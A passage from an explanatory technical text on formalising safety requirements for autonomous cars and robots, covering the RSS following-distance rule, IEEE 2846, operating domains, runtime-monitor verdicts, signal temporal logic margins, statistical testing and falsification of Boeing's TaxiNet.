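Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this distance into a driving rule called the proper response. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of at most *a* during its reaction time, and must then brake at a rate of at least b_rear until the gap is safe. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is too small.

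They prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead. The induction starts from a safe gap, because the rule for stopped cars lets a car set off only when it has one. Whenever the gap later becomes unsafe, it has only just crossed the limit, so there is still enough room for the response. The car then either regains a safe gap or comes to a stop, and the argument repeats from there.

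The resulting contract assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_front and never drives backwards, and guarantees that the rear car never hits the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, analyses cars driving in the same direction separately from cars driving towards each other. To do so, it assumes that a car must stop fully and change gear before switching between forwards and reverse.

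The numbers in the formula are different kinds of assumption. The front car's maximum braking is a property of someone else's vehicle, and the rear car cannot measure it. The rear car's minimum braking is partly a requirement on its software, which must command at least that much, and partly an assumption that the tyres and road allow it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow.

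An error in either assumed braking rate can be serious. Suppose a car follows 39 metres behind another because its makers assumed that it would brake at 6 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s (42 km/h). If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² but worn tyres limit the rear car to 4 m/s², the collision speed is about 18 m/s (64 km/h).

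The formula also assumes that both speeds are known exactly. If the front car's measured speed is 30 m/s but its true speed is 27 m/s, the calculated gap is about 11 metres too short. RSS handles such errors in a separate model of sensing. Anyone who uses only the distance formula therefore has to add a perception assumption, such as a limit on the error in the measured speed.

### What IEEE 2846 requires

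RSS is one company's proposal. IEEE, a professional association for engineers that publishes technical standards, has a more general standard, IEEE 2846, on what a self-driving car should assume about other road users. It doesn't prescribe a formula, so a maker can use RSS or some other model. For each of a set of common situations, it lists which quantities the model must put a limit on. IEEE (2022) gave examples in slides shortly before publication:

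| Situation | What the car has to assume a limit for |
|---|---|
| following another road user | how hard the road user ahead brakes |
| driving with someone behind | how hard the one behind accelerates, how weakly it brakes and how slowly it reacts |
| passing close beside someone | sideways speed, sideways acceleration and reaction time |
| a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | speed, how fast they change direction, and reaction time |
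| a junction with a blocked view | acceleration, braking and changes of direction by anyone who might be hidden |

The last row covers people no sensor has detected. A car passing a parked bus must allow for someone stepping out from behind the bus, but it may assume a limit on how fast that person accelerates.

The current edition is still IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022 and listed as active (IEEE, 2022). An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user. As of May 2026, IEEE was selling the approved draft and planned to issue the formal version over the summer (IEEE, 2026). A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how to find values for the limits and update them as a situation develops.

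IEEE 2846 leaves the values open. A manufacturer has to assume some limit on how hard the car ahead might brake, but the standard does not specify whether it should be 8 or 10 m/s². The limits have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", without giving a minimum rate.

IEEE's working group also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope, and says that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. This division of work is reasonable, but it leaves out the assumptions that Li and colleagues found underspecified. A manufacturer could comply with every row of the table while relying on a camera that fails to detect people in dark clothing.

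### Too cautious or too loose

Choosing a limit for pedestrian speed, for example, is difficult because measured speeds vary widely. In earlier studies listed in IEEE's slides, pedestrians at crossings averaged 1.5 to 1.9 m/s. One study of people crossing where they shouldn't recorded a maximum of 4.6 m/s, and the highest value listed is 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best Olympic sprinters at their peak.

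Consider a car at 50 km/h that needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It takes about 2.8 seconds to stop. In that time, the people around it could cover these distances:

| Assumed top speed of a pedestrian | Distance covered while the car stops |
|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | 5 m |
| 4.6 m/s | 13 m |
| 12.4 m/s | 35 m |

With the first limit, the car can ignore someone standing 6 metres from its path and may hit that person if they run. With the last limit, it would have to slow down for anyone within 35 metres, so on most city streets it would constantly have to drive very slowly.

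Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same choice in setting a limit on how hard the front car can brake. A higher limit makes their model sounder, because real cars will exceed it less often, but also makes driving more defensive. If the model assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, and they conclude that traffic could not flow normally. For cars 5 metres long travelling at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 2,450 cars per hour with gaps of 39 metres, 1,280 with gaps of 79 metres and 770 with gaps of 135 metres.

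Excessive caution can also be dangerous. Other drivers will often move into a gap of 79 metres. If the car follows the proper response literally, it must then brake at 4 m/s² until the gap is safe again, even though nothing is wrong ahead, and this could surprise the driver behind.

The harm from a limit that is too loose is harder to notice. The theorem remains true and the car drives smoothly, but the assumption fails so often that the guarantee gives little assurance. Suppose the car ahead brakes harder than the limit once in every 10,000 hours of driving. A fleet that drives a million hours a day would meet 100 such cases daily. Most would not end in a collision, because the following car usually has more than the minimum gap or the other driver brakes only briefly. But the maker still needs to know the rate to judge the risk, and can't get it from a limit of 8 m/s² alone.

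Li and colleagues therefore recommend stating uncertainty in two levels, as Peper and colleagues did for new environments:

Pr_data [ Pr_runs [ guarantee holds ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

For a braking limit, a maker could say with 99% confidence that the car ahead stays within the limit in at least 99.999% of journeys. The inner probability, 99.999%, describes what happens on the road, while the outer one, 99%, accounts for the chance that the data used to estimate it were misleading. Whoever chooses the limit must then decide how much risk to accept, instead of calling a figure "reasonable".

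Makers can avoid part of the trade-off by setting several limits instead of one. Pedestrians near a school may run into the road more often than people waiting at a crossing, and a lorry can't brake as hard as a sports car. A system that can tell such cases apart needs the most cautious value only where it applies. But the guarantee then rests on another perception assumption, that the system recognises the school or the lorry.

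### Who decides

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the numbers determine what every driver, human or robot, may expect of the others. Without common values, one company might assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² while another sells cars that brake at 10 m/s². The first company's guarantee would then fail when its cars follow the second's, even though both companies had met their own standards.

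According to IEEE's slides, regulations contained only two such numbers when IEEE 2846 appeared. A German rule allowed manufacturers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping classed any braking above 5 m/s² by the car itself as an emergency manoeuvre. In the example above, a car limited to braking at 5 m/s² would need a gap of about 66 metres if the vehicle ahead could brake at 10 m/s².

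In practice, industry has most of the influence. Eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, had voting rights in the IEEE group in May 2026, and regulators attended occasionally as observers. The companies know a great deal about traffic, but they have a commercial interest in cars that don't drive too slowly. Jack Weast, an Intel engineer who chaired the group, said in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the group had to give up the idea of perfect safety, which would limit cars to 5 mph or keep them off the road. He expected investigators to ask after a crash whether the car's assumptions about braking were right, which they can do only if the maker recorded those assumptions beforehand.

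Newer regulation seems to continue in this direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the working group explained during the drafting that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the maker's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). China told the same forum that its national rules would add more detailed provisions.

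The United Nations (2026) circulated one of the two texts, draft Regulation No. 185, to governments based on a submission of 28 July, and gave them six months to object. If it takes effect, the bounds will come largely from the maker, and an approval authority will judge the argument for them. This is better than relying on an expert's estimate with no recorded reason, such as the 30 seconds in the dressing study. But it does not give makers a common value for the braking of the car ahead, so the problem of the two companies remains.

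### Writing an operating domain that a system can notice leaving

Each of these numbers is valid only in some conditions. A car may be able to brake at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt but not on ice. The operating domain is the declared set of conditions in which the maker's assumptions are supposed to hold, and the system has to detect when it is about to leave that domain.

"Good weather on suitable roads" would not allow this, because no program can evaluate it. A usable domain consists of quantities with limits, along with a way to measure each one. An invented domain for the car with a least braking of 4 m/s² might begin like this:

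| Condition | The car is inside its domain if | How the car can tell |
|---|---|---|
| road | it is on a listed motorway | satellite position and a map |
| speed | it does at most 30 m/s | wheel sensors |
| grip | the tyres can brake at 4 m/s² or more | temperature, and wheel slip during light braking |
| visibility | it can see at least as far as it needs to stop | the furthest lane marking that the laser detects |

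The last limit depends on speed. At 30 m/s, the car needs 135 metres to stop, the value in the earlier table for a front car that could stop instantly. At 20 m/s, it needs about 65 metres. The car can therefore stay inside its domain in light fog by slowing down, whereas a fixed limit of 135 metres would force it to stop driving.

The car also has to act before it reaches the edge. If it approaches a bank of fog at 30 m/s, it loses about 30 metres of visibility every second. If it takes 2 seconds to confirm the reading, it has to respond when it can still see 195 metres, not 135. The specification can state what must follow:

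G (outside the domain → F[0,10] stopped in a safe place)

Here the 10 seconds are another assumed bound, since they rely on a hard shoulder or some other place to stop.

Bennaceur and colleagues write the domain of their simulated braking car as a set of scenarios D(θ), where θ stands for the features they varied, such as the weather. A separate condition, Φ_valid(D(θ)), determines which scenarios are admissible. They learned from cases such as extreme fog that they hadn't defined the limits of the domain well enough. They can check this condition in simulation because the program that creates each scene has exact values for the fog's thickness and the pedestrian's height.

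A car on the road has no such list. If its domain excludes pedestrians shorter than 1.2 metres and its detector overlooks small children, it will leave its domain without warning. The warehouse robot has the same problem with the assumption that nobody crouches in the aisle. A condition on the domain can provide a warning only if something other than the doubtful component can measure it. Otherwise, people have to enforce the condition in another way, such as with a fence around the aisle, or the system has to handle the cases that the condition excludes.

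Some conditions can be detected only from large amounts of data. For example, a statistical test can show that people crouch more often in this warehouse than in the test set, but only after the robot has driven past many people. The test is therefore better suited to deciding whether to keep using the robot than to stopping it in time to prevent an accident.

Narrowing the domain is also one of the three repairs that Bennaceur and colleagues allow when a system fails, along with changing the system and changing the requirement. Narrowing makes sense for extreme fog, which the car can detect and avoid. It would be a poor repair for the car's failure to brake for some children, because a car that drives through towns will meet children even if its stated domain excludes them.

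The new international rules don't yet give carmakers a common vocabulary for describing operating domains. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists a taxonomy for this among the topics that the UN's working group has left for later. Until the group agrees on one, two companies can both declare that their cars handle "light rain" and mean different amounts of rain.

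## What exactly counts as a violation?

Once a requirement contains a number such as 2 metres or 30 seconds, a program can check a recording of what happened against it. The program still needs rules for deciding what counts as a violation, because recordings often stop before the run is over, contain measurement errors and cover only some of the runs that matter. These rules also depend on the requirement. A single moment can violate "always stay at least 2 metres away", while "detect at least 90% of pedestrians" has to be judged over many pedestrians because it allows some misses.

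### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A run violates a safety property when its trace contains a bad prefix, a finite beginning that breaks the property however the run continues. Until then, a monitor (a program that reads the trace as it unfolds) must report some other verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, reject a plain "true" or "false" because either could turn out to be wrong as the run continues. Their earlier logic had a third verdict, "inconclusive", but some common requirements stayed inconclusive in every run. They therefore split "inconclusive" into two verdicts, for a total of four.

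Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define the four verdicts for runs that eventually end:

| Verdict | When it applies | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | every continuation satisfies the formula | "the robot eventually reaches the dock", once it is there |
| permanently violated | every continuation violates the formula | "the speed is always at most 1.5 m/s", once the robot has done 1.6 |
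| currently satisfied | the run would satisfy the formula if it ended now, but a continuation could violate it | the same speed limit, while the robot has kept to it |
| currently violated | the run would violate the formula if it ended now, but a continuation could satisfy it | "the robot eventually reaches the dock", while it is still on its way |

When the run ends, the current verdict becomes final. A robot still on its way to the dock when its shift ends has violated the requirement to reach it. Someone therefore has to define when a run ends, because the log may stop earlier, for example when the disk is full.

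### Why a response needs a deadline

Suppose that whenever the jacket slips off the dressing robot's gripper (r), the robot must eventually correct the problem (a):

G (r → F a)

This is a liveness requirement, so an unfinished recording cannot refute it, because the robot may still respond later, or confirm it, because the jacket may slip again and the robot may never respond. The monitor can therefore never return either permanent verdict. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the same argument for requests and acknowledgements and concludes that a monitor with only "true", "false" and "inconclusive" would be useless for such a property. With four verdicts, the monitor can at least report that a response is still due.

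A deadline changes this:

G (r → F[0,30] a)

If the jacket slips 12 seconds into the run and the robot has done nothing when the clock passes 42 seconds, the recording is a bad prefix. The formula still can't be permanently satisfied during the run, but a monitor can detect every violation as long as its clock keeps running. If the robot's computer and clock freeze, the log may never reach 42 seconds, so the monitor should have its own clock.

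Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a general test for timed formulas, which works by counting negations. "Always p" means "not eventually not p", so the first formula above is the same as

¬F (r ∧ ¬F a)

Every "eventually" operator (F) without a deadline must be inside an odd number of negations. The outer F meets this condition because it is inside one negation, but the inner F is inside two. Replacing the inner F with F[0,30] fixes this, since the rule doesn't apply to operators with a deadline. A formula that passes this test has a monitor that reports every violation and raises no false alarms.

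Some researchers use "monitorable" in a weaker sense. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) requires only that every recording have some continuation that would show whether the formula holds or is violated. The formula "never exceed 1.5 m/s, and eventually answer every request" is monitorable in this sense because the robot could always speed, which would show a violation. But a monitor would never report a robot that stays within the speed limit and ignores every request, so the formula isn't monitorable in Amara and colleagues' sense. An engineer who reads that a formula is monitorable should ask whether the monitor would catch all violations or only some.

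Both definitions assume that the trace is accurate. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer point out in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) that messages to a monitor can get lost, corrupted or reordered, and that those from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. The dressing robot, for example, must have dressed someone correctly before the task counts as complete. If the messages for these two events arrive in the wrong order, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. The monitor misses a real violation if the only message showing a speed of 1.6 m/s gets lost.

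### The satisfaction margin

For measured quantities, it also helps to know how close a run came to violating a formula. Signal temporal logic combines the temporal operators with time limits and with comparisons such as "distance ≥ 2". It comes with a way to calculate a satisfaction margin, a signed number that most papers call robustness. (This is unrelated to the local robustness of a neural network.) The calculation works upwards from the comparisons:

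| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| not p | the margin of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | the smaller of the two margins |
| p or q | the larger of the two margins |
| always p | the smallest margin of p over the period |
| eventually p | the largest margin of p over the period |

A run satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. Conventions differ for a margin of exactly zero. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive, while Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) count it as satisfying the formula in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*.

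Suppose that a robot must always stay at least 2 metres from a person, and its sensor gives four readings:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured distance | 5.1 m | 3.4 m | 2.3 m | 2.6 m |
| Margin of "distance ≥ 2" | 3.1 m | 1.4 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |

The margin of the "always" formula is the smallest of these, 0.3 metres. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the robot has certainly satisfied the formula at all four moments. If the error may be up to 0.5 metres, the true distance at the third reading was between 1.8 and 2.8 metres, so the robot may have violated the formula. With that sensor, only a reading below 1.5 metres would establish a definite violation.

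The margin applies only at the moments when the readings were taken. If the readings were a second apart, the person could have come within 1.8 metres between the third and fourth and stepped back again. To rule that out, engineers have to measure more often or assume a bound on how fast the gap can change.

If the run isn't over, the final margin is uncertain. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) extends the calculation to these partial traces by giving a range of possible margins. Suppose the robot must keep its distance for ten readings and has made four. The final margin can't exceed 0.3 metres, because of the third reading, but it could still fall to −2 metres if the robot touches the person. The range shrinks as readings arrive, and once it lies entirely on one side of zero, we know whether the run satisfies the formula.

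#### What sensor errors do to the verdict

People usually read the margin as the amount of error that the measurements can contain before the verdict changes. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) explains that this is safe but sometimes too pessimistic, because the calculation can underestimate the true amount. For example, the formula "the distance is at least 2 metres or at most 3 metres" is true of every distance, but at 2.5 metres its margin is only 0.5 metres. A monitor that relies on the margin would leave the verdict open for a sensor with an error of 0.8 metres, although no error could make the formula false.

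Knowing more about a sensor's errors can also settle an inconclusive verdict. In *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022) split the error into an offset that stays constant throughout the recording and a random part that changes with each reading. For example, a robot that follows a person must stay between 2 and 5 metres away. Its sensor has an offset of up to 0.5 metres and a random error of up to 0.5 metres, and it reads 1.3 metres at one moment and 5.7 metres at another. Each reading could be wrong by a full metre, so each true distance, taken alone, could have been acceptable. But the first could have been acceptable only if the offset makes the sensor read at least 0.2 metres too low, and the second only if it makes the sensor read at least 0.2 metres too high. The same offset can't do both, so the robot must have violated the requirement at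 least once, though nobody can tell when.

Such a verdict depends on the error limits in the sensor's data sheet. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the data sheet as a contract between the sensor's maker and the monitor's designer. A sensor whose errors exceed those limits can make the monitor's verdicts wrong.

No data sheet limits the error in a distance that a network estimates from camera images, so Hoxha and colleagues estimate that limit from data. They compare the network's estimates with the true margins in 1,066 recorded traffic scenes, then lower each new estimate enough that it is at or below the true margin with a probability of at least 90%. If the lowered estimate is at least zero, the monitor reports "safe". Otherwise it reports "uncertain", so it never reports a violation.

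Hoxha and colleagues tested this on 567 other scenes from the driving company Waymo, redrawn as small overhead pictures. One requirement was true at 62% of the moments tested. The monitor reported "safe" at 32.6% of all moments, and 8.6% of those reports were wrong. The 90% applied to a randomly chosen moment. When they required it to apply to whole scenes instead, the wrong reports disappeared, but the monitor reported "safe" at only 4.3% of moments. Both versions assume that new scenes come from the same mix as the 1,066 earlier scenes.

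Other conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the sleeve", have no obvious measured quantity, so a monitor needs another learned component to decide whether they are true. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that such components are often brittle and may not match the intended meaning.

#### A small margin is not a small danger

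The robot's requirement R, "if the nearest person is at most 2 metres away, the speed is at most 0.3 m/s", shows a limitation of the margin. An "if … then" formula is satisfied if the first part is false or the second part is true, so its margin is the larger of

distance − 2 and 0.3 − speed

Suppose the robot passes 1.9 metres from someone at 1.5 m/s. The two numbers are −0.1 and −1.2, so the margin is −0.1. The violation looks slight, even though the robot was moving at five times the permitted speed, because moving the person 10 centimetres further away would have satisfied the formula. The calculation also compares metres with metres per second, so measuring the distance in centimetres would change the result to −1.2. Engineers who want to rank violations by severity must first choose a scale for each quantity.

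### When one failure is not a violation

Some requirements cannot be violated by a single run. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant a loan should still refuse it if the applicant's income falls. Violating this rule takes two applications, one refused and the other approved with a lower income. The definition of a bad prefix extends to such requirements because a finite set of finite traces can be enough to show a violation. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* defines observations as such sets.

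A violation is harder to show when the requirement includes a probability. If a detector must find at least 90% of pedestrians, it may miss one, or even ten in a row, without violating the requirement. It violates the requirement only if its true detection rate is below 90%. Nobody can observe that rate directly, and tests can only show that some rates are implausible.

Suppose that the detector finds 84 pedestrians in 100 trials. If its true rate were exactly 90%, the probability of a result this bad or worse would be

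Σ_{k=0}^{84} C(100, k) · 0.9^k · 0.1^(100−k) ≈ 0.04

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. For a higher true rate, the probability would be even smaller. By the common 5% standard, the test is evidence of a violation. By a 1% standard it isn't, so people have to choose the standard before they see the result. The 0.04 is also not the probability that the detector meets its requirement. It means that if many detectors with a true rate of exactly 90% took this test, about 1 in 25 would do this badly by chance.

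A result above 90% doesn't show that the detector meets the requirement either. At the 5% standard, the possible results fall into three groups:

| Pedestrians found in 100 trials | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| 84 or fewer | the true rate is below 90% |
| 85 to 95 | neither conclusion |
| 96 or more | the true rate is above 90% |

The middle group is large because 100 trials is a small test. A detector with a true rate of 95%, well above the requirement, would score 96 or more only 44% of the time. A specification should therefore state who has the burden of proof. If the detector is acceptable unless a test shows a violation, a score of 85 is enough, but if its makers have to show that it meets the requirement, it needs at least 96.

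Rare failures take far more trials. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 must have at most a 5% chance of producing no failures:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 2,995, so engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,700 trials in total. They also have to set the test plan in advance, because a team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 trials in a row without a failure from almost any detector.

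These calculations assume that the trials are independent, have the same chance of failure, and represent the conditions of use. Images from a video are not independent, because if the detector misses the crouching worker in one image, it will probably miss the same worker in the next. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 300 encounters with 10 images each, and the detector either detects the person in all 10 or in none. Then there are only 300 independent trials, which support a failure rate below about 1 in 100.

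Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system meets the strictest requirements. The lane-keeping car in Shahbeigi and colleagues' case study must have a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Supporting that figure by testing would take about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and any change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

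### When the assumption fails

A component trivially satisfies a contract with assumption A and guarantee G whenever A is false. For example, the person-detector's contract assumes a lit aisle. If the detector misses someone during a power cut and the robot drives into them at full speed and injures them, the accident does not count as a violation, because the assumption was false.

Critics can fairly object that this encourages suppliers to write demanding assumptions. If a supplier adds the assumption that everyone in the aisle stands upright, the detector no longer violates its contract when it misses a crouching worker, even though it has not improved.

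The verdict applies only to the detector. The robot's requirement R has no conditions on lighting or posture, so the robot violates R in both cases. In Zave and Jackson's relation, D, S ⊨ R, the domain assumptions D and the specification S together entail R. If this relation holds and R is false, at least one of D and S must also be false. An investigator who finds that the controller met its specification therefore knows that an assumption failed. This works only if somebody judges R without adding the suppliers' assumptions to it.

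#### Which failures does an assumption excuse?

Even with a fixed assumption, there are several ways to write the contract. Let *a* mean "the aisle is lit" and *g* mean "the signal is on if a person is within 4 metres". Imagine a day with a power cut at 17:00, on which the detector may miss someone before, during or after the cut:

| Contract | Formula | Miss at 14:00, lights on | Miss during the power cut | Miss at 19:00, lights back on |
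|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole run | (G a) → (G g) | no violation | no violation | no violation |
| until the first failure | ¬(a U (a ∧ ¬g)) | violation | no violation | no violation |
| moment by moment | G (a → g) | violation | no violation | violation |

Under the first formula, a miss doesn't count as a violation if the lights go out for one minute in the evening, even three hours later. A monitor therefore can't report a permanent violation while the lights are on, because they might still go out. The other two formulas are safety properties, so a miss at 14:00 with the lights on is immediately a permanent violation.

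Xiao and colleagues avoid the delay by judging A and G separately. They report a failure as soon as the guarantee is permanently violated but the assumption isn't. However, they still judge a finished run as a whole, so a later assumption failure can cancel an earlier report. The moment-by-moment formula is usually better for the detector. It may be slightly too strict if the camera needs time to adjust after the lights come back, but engineers can allow for that by changing *a* to "the aisle has been lit for the last 5 seconds".

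#### Watching the assumption

The usual reply to the objection is to make assumption failures visible. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, extend the contract to

(A → G) ∧ (¬A → alarm)

Now a system that stays silent when its assumption fails has violated its contract. For the aisle, a light sensor could raise the alarm.

Sokolsky and colleagues also show that such a monitor can miss harmful failures. They consider a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of satellite positions. Each line of the list gives a time, a latitude and a longitude. If a new sensor adds the altitude, one version of the program reads it as the time of the next position, and its monitor will probably soon detect impossible values. A second version reads whole lines and harmlessly ignores the extra number. But if the sender leaves out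 the line breaks, the second version reads only the first position and calculates a wrong distance. Its monitor raises no alarm because it checks the values that the program has read, and those look normal.

The detector can't raise an alarm about a crouching worker it doesn't notice, so people have to check the assumed limit on the share of crouching people by counting. Suppose the assumption is that at most 1% of the people the robot meets are crouching, and a supervisor counts 4 among 100 people observed independently. If the true share were 1%, the probability of counting 4 or more would be about 0.02, so the count is good evidence that the assumption is false.

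It also helps to make somebody responsible for each assumption. In *Who is to Blame?* (2019), which covers programs spread over several computers, each monitor reports "my fault" or "not my fault". A monitor may rely on an assumption about the other parts only if their monitors guarantee it. In the warehouse, the detector's supplier could assume a lit aisle only if the building's operator guarantees one, and the power cut would then violate the operator's contract. This works less well for "nobody crouches", because workers have good reasons to crouch and no one can promise that they won't.

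#### What to do outside the assumption

An alarm doesn't stop the robot, so the specification also needs a fallback, like the rule that a car must stop in a safe place after leaving its operating domain. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, formalise a closely related idea for business processes. Their "compensation constraints" take effect when another rule has been permanently violated, and they compare these to legal obligations that arise only when someone has failed to meet an earlier one. For the robot, a fallback could be

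G (¬lit → F[0,1] (speed = 0 ∨ lit))

This means that within a second of darkness, the robot must have stopped or the lights must be back on. The formula has no exception for darkness, so a robot that drives on through a power cut now violates its specification, whether or not it hits anyone.

The fallback also assumes that the brakes work, that the light sensor detects the darkness quickly, and that nobody is directly in front of the robot when the lights go out. At 1.5 m/s, the robot could travel up to 1.5 metres in the one second it has to stop. A shorter deadline or a lower normal speed would reduce that distance, and a bumper that cuts the power on contact would protect people if the light sensor failed. Stopping must also be safe in itself, which it isn't always when the robot is helping someone keep their balance.

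## How are violations found before and during operation?

Engineers can look for violations before a system goes into use, by analysing or simulating it, and while it runs, by attaching a monitor. The two main kinds of tool for use beforehand are verifiers and falsifiers. A verifier either proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range or returns a counterexample. A falsifier runs simulations repeatedly, looking for one with a negative satisfaction margin, which means that the run violated the formula.

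### Proof and search

A toy network shows how a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs. The network has one input x, between 0 and 4, and two units, each of which outputs either zero or a positive number:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

Suppose the output must never exceed 4.5. A tester who tries 0, 1, 2 and 3 gets 0, 0, 2 and 4 and finds nothing wrong. A verifier instead divides the range according to which units are active:

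| Range of x | Active units | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | the first | 2x − 2 | 4 |
| 3 to 4 | both | x + 1 | 5 |

Every x above 3.5 breaks the limit, so the verifier can return x = 4 as a counterexample. If the limit were 5, the same three calculations would prove that the network always meets it.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the work still grows quickly with network size. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that formal verification is severely difficult to apply directly to large models, because of their size and because there is no specification to verify.

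A falsifier avoids both problems because it runs the whole system and checks a requirement on its overall behavior. It picks conditions, simulates a run and calculates the margin, which it can use to choose the next conditions. For example, it can try similar conditions after a run that comes close to a violation. But finding no violation doesn't rule out violations under conditions it didn't try. A search directed by earlier results also doesn't give a failure rate, because it tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use.

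### Searching for failures of a taxiing aircraft

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied a falsifier to TaxiNet, Boeing's camera-based network for steering a taxiing aircraft. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley. Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley team which images the network had been trained on, so the team didn't know in advance where the gaps might be.

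Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the runway's centreline. The team wrote a short program that described the conditions to search:

- The time is between 6 am and 6 pm.
- The sky has one of six types of cloud, and it rains in a third of the runs.
- The aircraft starts up to 2,000 metres along the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction.

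A flight simulator then produced the camera images and the aircraft's movement for 30 seconds. Since an aircraft that starts 8 metres away can't meet the requirement at once, the team allowed it 10 seconds to do so:

F[0,10] G (|distance| ≤ 1.5)

The margin of this formula is 1.5 minus the largest distance from the centreline after the first 10 seconds. The formula does not cover those first 10 seconds, so an aircraft could leave the runway after 5 seconds, return by the tenth and still satisfy it. Fremont and colleagues also counted how often the aircraft left the runway, which helps to catch such cases.

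The aircraft satisfied the formula in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and left the runway in 9.1%. These rates show that the network had serious problems, though they don't estimate how often the aircraft would fail at a real airport, where few aircraft start 8 metres off the centreline. The team plotted the margins against each condition to find the causes of the failures.

Two causes were easy to identify. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and it steered the aircraft completely off the runway at around 1,350 to 1,500 metres, where a crossing runway interrupts the painted lines. The margin there was about −30 metres.

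The third cause, the aircraft's own shadow, was less obvious. In clear weather, the network did well at noon but badly at 2 or 3 pm, although the images were still bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. To test whether it was responsible, they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared.

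They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft satisfied the formula every time, so all the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

#### What retraining fixed

The team then trained new versions of the network on simulated images, using the same number of images as Boeing had:

| Training images | Runs that satisfied the formula | Runs that left the runway |
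|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| random conditions from the search program | 82% | 3.9% |
| conditions spread evenly over the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The extra images also helped at the intersection, where the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed by several metres. But elsewhere on the runway, the version trained on them did worse than the other two retrained versions.

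Training a network on its failures can make it worse. Fremont and colleagues took the version that scored 82%, added 20% more images and trained it further. It reached 85% when the extra images came from ordinary conditions, but fell to 73% when they came only from the intersection. Engineers can use counterexamples to see where a network fails, but adding those cases to the training data doesn't reliably fix the failures. Fremont and colleagues say a failure rate of 14% is not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

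A falsifier also finds failures only in the conditions that people let it vary. The team originally included a tyre mark on the runway but removed it because it had a negligible effect in early experiments. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, later ran a TaxiNet network on a runway where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. In many simulations, the aircraft left the runway there.

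### From an English sentence to a monitor in flight

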